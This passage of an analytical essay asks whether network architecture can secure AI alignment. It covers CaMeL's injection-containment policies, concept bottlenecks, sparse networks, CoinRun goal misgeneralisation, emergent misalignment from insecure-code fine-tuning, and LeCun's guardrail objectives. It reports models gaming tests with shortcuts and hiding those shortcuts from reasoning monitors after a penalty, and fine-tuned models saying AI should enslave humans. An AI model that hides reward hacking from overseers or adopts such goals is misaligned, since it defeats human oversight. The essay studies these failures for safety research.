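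Labels record where information came from, not whether it is true. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, CaMeL will pass the wrong time on to a user who asks for a summary. This violates no policy, because the user is allowed to read the email. To catch the mistake, the system would have to check the time against something outside the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must also specify and maintain the policies, and that people who constantly have to approve actions may start approving everything. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through. Like any specification, a policy can be too weak or too strict. For example, "Send only to recipients the user trusts" would let the agent send one client's contract to another client if the user trusts both.

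Even a perfect policy would not determine the agent's goal. If a mistake in the reward taught the tank agent to use as much energy as possible, the shield would not stop it, because the tank would neither overflow nor run dry. CaMeL similarly protects a plan from outsiders but not from the model that writes it. Its policies limit the damage a bad plan can do, but an assistant allowed to sort job applications could still rank the weakest candidates first.

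Defenders of containment reply that it was never meant to supply good goals. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* calls a system with a control layer around its model a "smaller and far more achievable" aim than a safe model. The article cites a 1972 US Air Force study, which said that a component that decides what a program may do must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A language model with billions of weights meets none of these conditions, but a small program outside the model can meet all three. The article adds that even a perfectly aligned model could not show an auditor who had used it or on what data.

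The article overstates CaMeL's security by calling it provable, because the theorem is missing and CaMeL's tracking has gaps. But the article's main argument is sound for harms that people can recognise from the action itself, such as a payment to an unknown account. seL4 and the water tank show that engineers can enforce rules about such actions without trusting the program they restrict.

The argument weakens as people give agents more to do. An assistant that can only read a calendar needs little trust. An agent that buys hospital supplies must be able to spend money, and a limit on each payment will not stop it from choosing a supplier whose gloves tear.

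## Networks built to have readable internal concepts

A spending limit also can't show why the hospital's agent chose the supplier with the poor gloves. If staff could read the model's reasons, they might see that it chose on price alone. Some researchers build networks in which certain internal values are labeled with concepts people understand. In the ambitious version of this idea, the right internal structure would let people inspect a system's reasoning and thereby secure its alignment. That would require the labels to be accurate and people to be able to correct the problems they find.

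### Identifying a bird from named features

An ordinary image network goes straight from a photograph to the name of a species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that first predict a list of named concepts, such as "black wing", and then answer from those predictions alone. In symbols,

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\hat c$ the list of concept values and $\hat y$ the species. The training data must give the right concepts for each photograph as well as the right species.

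Suppose such a network has to tell two similar cuckoos apart, and its last step adds up weighted concepts:

- yellow-billed cuckoo = 3 × (yellow bill) + (brown back)
- black-billed cuckoo = 3 × (black bill) + (brown back)

For a photograph taken at sunset, the network outputs 0.7 for "yellow bill", 0.3 for "black bill" and 0.9 for "brown back". These give scores of 3.0 for "yellow-billed" and 1.8 for "black-billed", so the network classifies the bird as yellow-billed. A birdwatcher who realises that the evening light has coloured the bill can set "yellow bill" to 0 and "black bill" to 1. The scores become 0.9 and 3.9, which changes the classification to black-billed without retraining.

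Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no features, to compare an ordinary network with bottleneck networks trained in three ways. In the first, the two parts are trained together. In the other two, they are trained separately, and the second part is trained on either the true concepts or the first part's predictions.

| Network | Wrong species |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% |
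| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately, second part on true concepts | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately, second part on predicted concepts | 24.3% |

The bottleneck networks got only about 3% of the individual features wrong. To imitate corrections by a human expert, the researchers replaced predicted features with the true ones from the dataset. This made the species predictions considerably more accurate, though they usually had to correct several groups of features. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

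The wiring guarantees that two photographs with the same concept values get the same answer, whatever the network's weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the number labelled "black bill" measures the colour of the bill. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this problem in one x-ray network whose training put little emphasis on accurate concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

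### Information hidden in the decimals

A concept value can encode information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network outputs 0.90 for "black bill" when the bird is in a forest and 0.92 when it is on a beach. A person reads both as "yes", but the network's last step can use the difference to infer the habitat and guess the species from that.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept. When they predicted the grade from the concept's true value, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained the network's two parts together, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, although all the information passed through one number labeled as that concept. The true value could not have produced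 such accurate predictions, so the number must have carried other information. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value, 0.44 with joint training, and 0.79 or 0.75 with the two kinds of separate training.

When the two parts are trained separately, the concept part is not rewarded for encoding the answer, but leakage can still happen. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the network should have done no better than chance. It was right 69% of the time. The concept part had been trained before the odd-even task was introduced, but its probabilities still varied with the shape of each digit, and the second part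 learned to use that variation.

Another of their experiments shows how much can leak. Each case had three independent numbers, and the network had to say whether at least two were positive. The concepts covered only the first two numbers. If both are positive or both negative, the answer is settled. If they differ, which happens half the time, everything depends on the missing third number. The researchers measured how often a method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. With the true concepts, a quarter of such pairs are tied, and guessing gets half of those wrong, so the best possible score is

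$$1 - \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875.$$

The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. It had packed almost everything it needed about the third number into the values for the other two.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the network an extra unnamed number to hold information the named concepts left out. The named concepts still leaked, and the extra number did not reliably represent the missing concept. Removing correlations between the concepts did not stop leakage either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still contain a lot of information about each other.

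### Whether leakage should be eliminated

One fix is to round every concept to "yes" or "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this worked on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Rounding reduced accuracy from a high level to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Rounding limits how much information each concept can carry, but it doesn't fix what the concept means. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to encode any of 200 bird species. If training rewards the right species much more than accurate concepts, the architecture doesn't prevent the network from learning such a code. To prevent this, engineers need to round the concepts and also train the two parts separately, the second on the true concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based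 Models*, treat networks built this way as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues were more pessimistic because they found that even rounded answers to meaningless questions can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

For other networks, Parisini and colleagues measure leakage using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept leaks information about the answer $Y$ if

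$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

meaning that the network's version of the concept, $\hat C_i$, reveals more about the answer than the true concept $C_i$ does. A second measure does the same for what one concept reveals about another. Both scores predicted well how networks would respond to human corrections.

In the paper's medical example, a network recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. The network may then learn to encode signs of spread in the value for "aggressive". A doctor who corrects that value would unknowingly erase the information about spread too, which could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how aggressive the tumour is.

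*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a network without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird features, a strict bottleneck identified 48% of birds correctly, while a network with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73%. The second network was penalized during training for wrong answers after someone had supplied the true features, and it learned to respond properly to corrections. Its named features were about as accurate as the strict network's, and the two networks relied on largely the same features for each species.

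This argument is convincing for bird identification, where people mostly want the right species and a way to fix mistakes. It is much weaker for alignment, because a hidden goal could be in the 500 numbers that have no names. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the safety objections legitimate but sees them as a problem with neural networks in general, and does not try to answer them.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

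Until recently, concept bottlenecks mostly handled narrow tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with about 8 billion weights. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using a set of over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict these concepts along with the text. Its score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed features and a remainder.

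On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its concept layer makes up 4% of its weights. In experiments with smaller models, the performance lost by adding such a layer did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. These are the company's own results, but they count against the common view that readable structure must reduce capability more as models grow.

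The sum is exact for any weights, but the accuracy of a concept's label still depends on training. An independent test also casts doubt on how useful the labels are for fixing mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B short descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those in danger. It missed 85 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger.

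| Concepts changed | Missed cases fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 related to the danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. The researchers had switched the concepts off in both, which makes it even less likely that the repairs worked through the concepts' meaning. The test was limited by Steerling-8B's poor initial performance on the task and by the researchers' use of a keyword search to classify answers as warnings. Still, it suggests that editing a named concept in a language model can be much less predictable than changing the bill colour in the cuckoo example.

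Basu and colleagues found a related problem in an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, but the model itself flagged only 65 of 144 dangerous cases. The information was easy to read from inside the network, but it often didn't affect the answer.

### Confining knowledge and removing connections

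Other designs put less trust in labels. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which controls where a network stores what it learns. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. With gradient routing, the engineers choose for each kind of example which weights it may adjust. In simplified form, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m(x)\, \nabla_w \text{loss}(x),$$

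where $\eta$ is the step size and $m(x)$ is 1 for weights that example $x$ may change and 0 for the rest.

In their largest experiment, the researchers made a language model with 0.7 billion weights store what it learned from 20 virus-related words in a small part of the network. They then deleted that part and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. Even after further training on a little virology text, the model gave the correct next token in virology text about 17% less probability than before, compared with about 3% less in ordinary text. Most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so related knowledge had collected in the same part of the network without anyone labelling it.

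The procedure guarantees that a labelled example does not directly adjust weights outside its assigned region, but it can't guarantee that the rest of the network learns nothing about viruses from unlabelled text. The 17% drop also falls far short of removing that knowledge completely. If the knowledge were dangerous, engineers would have to test the network to find out what remained.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, are easier to read because they have few connections. Training forces nearly all weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, so researchers can trace the connections that a task uses. One small model had learned to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its units detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later step copied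 the type from the opening mark. To check this explanation, the researchers disabled everything except the traced parts and found that the model could still do the task. It failed when they disabled the traced parts instead.

At the same level of skill, the parts of a sparse model needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. The design also controls only the number of connections. People still have to work out what each one does, and the tasks studied, such as choosing a quotation mark, are much simpler than deciding whether to tell a user the truth.

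### Reasoning in ordinary language

Today's leading language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that anyone can read. The proposed Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals, would also express its reasoning as natural-language statements. Developers check the written reasoning of current models for shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the tests it has to pass instead of solving the problem. But while a concept bottleneck's answer depends only on its readable concepts, a language model can also draw on the original question and on calculations that it never writes out.

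*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so counting only the mentions would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and not part of any released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at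 the end. But training had made the reasoning a less complete record of the model's shortcuts, although the channel itself had not changed. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### The alignment-by-architecture programme

Li makes a much stronger claim for internal structure in the 2026 version of *Structural Decoupling*. Li divides a system into a scaffold, which sorts each input into a context, and a flow, which works out an answer within that context. A medical system, for example, might have one context for children and another for adults. Li argues that most alignment failures are faults in the scaffold, so engineers should train and inspect it separately from the flow.

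The central quantity is width, the smallest number of contexts needed to cover a problem so that one stable, accurate predictor is enough for each. According to one theorem, a system with fewer contexts than the width has a minimum error that no amount of data can remove. The proof assumes that such a system must mix incompatible contexts and that every mixture reduces accuracy by at least a fixed amount, which is already very close to the conclusion.

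Another theorem bounds how easily the system can fit random noise, which in turn limits how much worse it can do on new cases than on its training data. The bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(e(K-1)n/d)}{n}} \;+\; L K\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of contexts and $d$ a measure of how many ways the scaffold could sort inputs. $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G})$ measures how flexible the predictors are, and $L$ how sharply the penalty for errors can change. The first term depends on the sorting and the second on the predictors. Li concludes that engineers should train the scaffold and the predictors with separate signals. This is a reasonable design idea, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because an upper bound does not show that training both together gives worse results.

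The design does provide one guarantee by construction. If ordinary training cannot change the scaffold, and engineers freeze the predictors for established contexts, then learning in one context cannot directly alter the sorting or the predictor for another. This could help prevent a system from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. But in Li's formula all contexts share a first stage that processes the input, so unless engineers freeze that stage too, training in one context could still change the answers in the others.

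*Structural Decoupling* contains no experiments. Li points to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones, as evidence that behaviour and inner structure can develop at different speeds. But Li notes that the known examples involve a single context, so they cannot test claims about sorting between several contexts. Li leaves to future work both the measurement of width in large language models and procedures for certifying a scaffold.

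The deeper difficulty is that the scaffold does not test whether a context reflects what people want before making it permanent. It tests only whether the same sorting keeps recurring, whether one predictor works throughout the context, and whether merging it with another context would increase errors. Suppose the used-car network learns from marks in which paying customers' cars get two extra points. "Paying customer" and "everyone else" would then pass all three tests as separate contexts. Li wants several independent checks before anything becomes permanent, which might catch the bias if one of them measured honesty, but the theory does not provide such a check. Without it, the design would store the bias in the scaffold and protect it from ordinary training.

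## The same architecture trained into different goals

Li's design would make permanent whatever training had put into the scaffold. With any architecture, researchers can test how much of a system's goal comes from its structure and how much from its training. They keep the architecture fixed, change the training, and check whether the goal changes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

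Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by touching the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, their trained agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, while a program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it 55.5% of the time. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Two of the five researchers worked for a company promoting its own remedy, but this comparison doesn't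 depend on the remedy.

The agent's network has two outputs, which share most of their layers. One chooses the next move and the other estimates future reward. Koch and colleagues found that the estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. So the two outputs had apparently learned different wrong goals from the same training, "reach the wall" for the reward estimate and "move right" for the choice of moves.

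The network may not even have tracked the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should get help from an expert. When the program's input was the game's image, it requested help 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. When its input was only the agent's internal activations, it requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

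### Changing the goal by changing the levels

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the same architecture while placing the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as the share rose, and even 2% made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

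Such a small change will not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that would expose it are too rare. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 97% of training levels. Scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner does perfectly in those levels and loses at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average is at most 0.03 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.05 of the best average, it may stop at this mouse. In general, the wrong goal can survive whenever

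$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of levels that distinguish the two goals and $\varepsilon$ is how far from the best average training may stop. The theorem says that this can happen, not that it will. In experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in two maze games and 1% in a third.

The researchers also studied training that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If this search works perfectly, the agent provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score for any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that training can reach the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. With the same network architecture as before, the strongest version of this method learned the right goal in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. But that version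 was given the best possible score for each level. In one game, a version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

CoinRun agents are tiny by current standards, but the same thing can happen in large language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. The later *Nature* version of the paper reports rates of up to 50%.

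The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. Models trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. The architecture and the code were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the context in which the model learned to write the code.

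*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that by November 2026 researchers had observed the effect in several model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning made only a very restricted kind of change to the weights. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. The apparent recovery of misaligned models after only a few good examples depended largely on the length of the answers.

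Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona the model had already learned from its original training text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that earlier training matters. A model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried kept the model better aligned without making it worse at the narrow task.

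These doubts matter much more for predicting how often fine-tuning will corrupt a model than for judging what architecture can guarantee, because one model that can be trained into different goals is enough to show that its architecture does not fix its goal.

### A hundred training runs on the same data

Training can even give different results when the data are identical. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same version of BERT and used the same examples, and the runs differed only in the random order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

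The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model that only checks whether the words match will wrongly predict that it does. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

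| Test | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% |

A later analysis, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes evidence that the models that used grammar and those that mostly matched words had settled into separate regions of low training error. The usual test could not distinguish these two solutions.

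BERT only classifies sentences here, so this experiment is about rules and not goals. It still undermines the assumption that careful tests of one trained system show how another with the same architecture and data will behave.

### Why a guarantee for all weights leaves the goal open

These results support a short argument. Write $\pi_w$ for the policy that an architecture follows with weights $w$, meaning what it does in each situation. A guarantee for all weights has the form

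$$\text{for every } w,\ \pi_w \text{ has property } P.$$

Suppose an architecture guarantees property $P$ for all weights, and that some weights $w_1$ give an aligned policy while other weights $w_2$ give a misaligned one. Both policies have $P$, so we can't use $P$ to tell which one a system follows. This is true of every property the architecture guarantees, however sophisticated the proof. The car network is the simplest case, since its marks lie between 0 and 10 whether they are honest or dishonest.

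Such guarantees are still useful, since they exclude every policy that breaks a rule engineers can write down. The argument doesn't apply to a proof about one particular set of weights, which could in principle separate $w_1$ from $w_2$. But that proof would need alignment stated as a formula, which nobody has done.

### Architectures too weak for the wrong policy

The argument fails if the architecture cannot represent the misaligned policy. For example, if the car network never receives information about the seller, it can't add two points for paying customers. Withholding this information barely affects honest marks, because they don't depend on who is selling the car. Engineers would still have to check that nothing else in the mechanic's report, such as the garage's name, reveals the seller.

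Restricting a network's architecture works when the bad policy needs a capability the good one doesn't. In CoinRun, the good policy needs more, because a program can move right without looking at the screen but has to find the coin to collect it. Any learning network able to collect coins could almost certainly also learn to run past them, so making the network weaker would remove the right policy before the wrong one.

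Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were worried about learned optimisers, trained networks that search for the actions that best serve some internal objective. Training selects such a network for its results, so its internal objective may differ from the training objective. A table that learns a separate answer for every input can never be a learned optimiser, but it also learns nothing about inputs it has not encountered. This makes it useless for a game like chess, where new positions constantly arise.

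Restricting a general assistant through its architecture would probably also make it much less useful. An assistant that can explain a contract to a client has enough information to mislead the client about it, and it's hard to see how an architecture could allow the explanation but make the deception impossible.

### How architecture changes the odds

However, an architecture that can hold both policies may still make training much more likely to find one of them, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network with more weights than training data has infinitely many settings that fit the data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. The data can't determine which of these settings training reaches, so the result depends on the architecture, the training procedure, the starting weights and when training stops.

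Koch and colleagues saw such a bias in another maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The training data gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, yet the agent almost always chose the yellow star.

Hubinger and colleagues expected architecture to affect whether learned optimisers appear. Large networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, seemed more likely to produce them. They also offered a simple model of when training favours a learned optimiser. Suppose the task contains $N$ situations that each need a different strategy. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend, and spends $f(x)$ of it on giving the network an ability $x$ to search for itself. It divides the rest among the situations, so each one benefits from

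$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose each unit of search ability takes 100 units of training effort. With 10 situations, adding a unit of search reduces direct training by 10 units per situation and adds only 1 back to each, which is a net loss. With 1,000 situations, it reduces direct training by only 0.1 per situation and still adds 1, which is a net gain. The same architecture could therefore end up with or without a learned optimiser, depending on how varied its task is. The model is speculative and its assumptions are crude, as its inventors acknowledge.

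They also considered building the search procedure into the system and training only the part that predicts reward. This would remove some causes of a wrong objective, but they concluded that it "does not guarantee robust alignment", because the training data still don't determine what the learned part will predict in new situations.

A few experiments have varied the architecture while holding the data fixed. In one that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Some types consistently learned the same rule from run to run, while others strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the second rule in others. Architecture clearly mattered here, and for certain types it made the outcome quite predictable.

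*Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares five versions of a small language model that differ only in how many of their attention heads use one formula instead of another. Attention heads are the parts of the model that weigh which words matter to each other. All five versions started with the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. The choice of formula made little difference to how well they predicted words in text like the training data, but a large and uneven difference on unfamiliar kinds of text. The experiment did not measure goals, but if goals behave similarly, ordinary tests would largely miss the effect of an architectural choice on a system's goal, and that effect would show up in the unforeseen situations that alignment is about.

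Engineers would also need to know which architecture favours the goal they want. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that a geometric constraint stopped a network from learning the general rule for combining rearrangements of five objects, apparently because the constraint did not match the structure of the task. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), matching an architecture to a dataset is still largely trial and error, and researchers lack good ways to compare architectures without testing them. Matching an architecture to a goal is unlikely to be easier, because goals are harder to measure than accuracy.

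McCoy and colleagues recommend stronger inductive biases as one way to make training more consistent. This could well make bad outcomes rarer, but a bias only changes probabilities. Even if 100 training runs all produced the intended goal, the chance of failure on the next run could still be about 3%, since a process with that failure rate would complete 100 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Repeated runs are also weak evidence of how the system would behave in situations the tests didn't include. Even the weakest kind of guarantee would require a proof that bounds the chance of a bad outcome. LawZero is attempting such a proof for its predictor, which is designed to have no goals.

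## LeCun's proposal for hard-wired objectives

Since training can put different goals into the same architecture, engineers might try to store the goal where training cannot change it. LeCun (2022) proposed such a system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Engineers write a formula that scores how bad a situation is, then lock it. The system learns how the world works and searches for actions whose predicted results get a low score.

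### How the system plans

Suppose a robot has to carry a crate across a factory floor where people are working. The perception module turns the camera images into a list of numbers $s$ that describes the current state of the world. The world model predicts how an action would change that state. The cost module gives any state, real or predicted, a single number that is higher for worse states. The actor proposes actions.

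The robot then plans as follows.

1. Perception estimates the starting state $s_0$, including the positions of the crate and the workers.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_T$, such as driving straight across.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: $s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. A route that hits a worker gets a high total.
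5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the simulation until it has a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, takes new readings and plans again.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control and have used predictive models this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from experience.

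The cost of a state is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The first sum is the intrinsic cost. Each $IC_i$ is a fixed term for one drive, such as avoiding extreme heat, and $u_i$ is its weight. The second sum is the critic, a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later, so the system does not have to simulate the distant future. To train the critic, the system retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time after it, then adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state.

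### Why LeCun expects such systems to be safe

In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divides a system's cost function into a task objective, which measures how far the system is from finishing its job, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails score every step of a plan. LeCun says this design would make the system "controllable & safe", whereas developers of language models rely on fine-tuning.

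The 2022 paper suggests that cost could rise when the system wields a dangerous tool or when people nearby are in pain, and fall when they are joyful, which LeCun compares to empathy. In a 2025 social media post, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that even if AI systems become better than scientists at solving individual problems, "we will still be their boss". To build a submission guardrail, designers would have to express that expectation as a formula.

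The slides also contain an argument that language models cannot be made safe. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. The argument has also become less convincing over time. According to 金融界's Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), LeCun had acknowledged by October 2026 that AI can prove mathematical theorems, which often takes long chains of correct steps.

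LeCun's better argument against relying on fine-tuning is that developers can train a model on common questions, but users can ask an unlimited number of others, which the model may handle badly. A planner that checks each new plan against a fixed objective does not need an example of every situation. However, its world model and objective must work in situations nobody foresaw, so the problem of unfamiliar cases moves to those parts of the system.

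### What the wiring secures

The design has two advantages, which hold regardless of what the world model and the critic have learned. Training cannot rewrite the intrinsic cost, so engineers know where the system's basic objective is written and can read it, which nobody could do with the CoinRun agent. The cost module also scores every plan before the system acts on it.

Hard-wired objectives guarantee less than they seem to, because a separate module, the configurator, adjusts their weights $u_i$ to suit the task. If it sets a guardrail's weight to 0, the guardrail's formula stays locked but has no effect. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments of the intrinsic cost could make the drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. Engineers could lock the guardrails' weights as well as their formulas.

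The system can also act without planning. Because planning is slow, LeCun adds a policy network that learns to imitate the planner's choices and then acts directly on the output of perception, without using the world model or the cost module. A robot might need such reflexes to catch a falling box. But the policy network can produce the wrong action in unfamiliar situations, and no guardrail checks the action first. An enforcement layer outside the network could block some bad reflexes.

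Finally, a guardrail that only adds to a plan's cost can be outweighed. If a harmful plan's task cost is 4 points lower than a safe plan's and its guardrail cost is only 3 points higher, the planner will choose the harmful plan. Engineers can avoid this trade-off by making the planner reject every plan whose predicted harm exceeds a fixed limit. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to build such systems, may mean this by planning "subject to safety guardrails".

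### Two ways to clean a tank

Even a strict limit works only on predicted harm. Suppose a system in a chemical plant has to clean a tank. Plan A uses water and takes five hours. Plan B uses a cleaning agent and takes one hour, but the agent reacts with residue in the tank and releases a gas that injures a worker. The world model has never encountered this reaction and predicts no gas. The task cost is 1 per hour, and the guardrail adds 1,000 for each person hurt. The system therefore predicts a total cost of 5 for Plan A and 1 for Plan B, and it chooses Plan B.

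| Plan | Task cost | Predicted harm | Predicted total | Actual harm | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, water | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, cleaning agent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Although the wiring works as designed, the guardrail passes both plans and the planner picks B. Raising the penalty to a million would not help, because the system would multiply it by zero predicted injuries.

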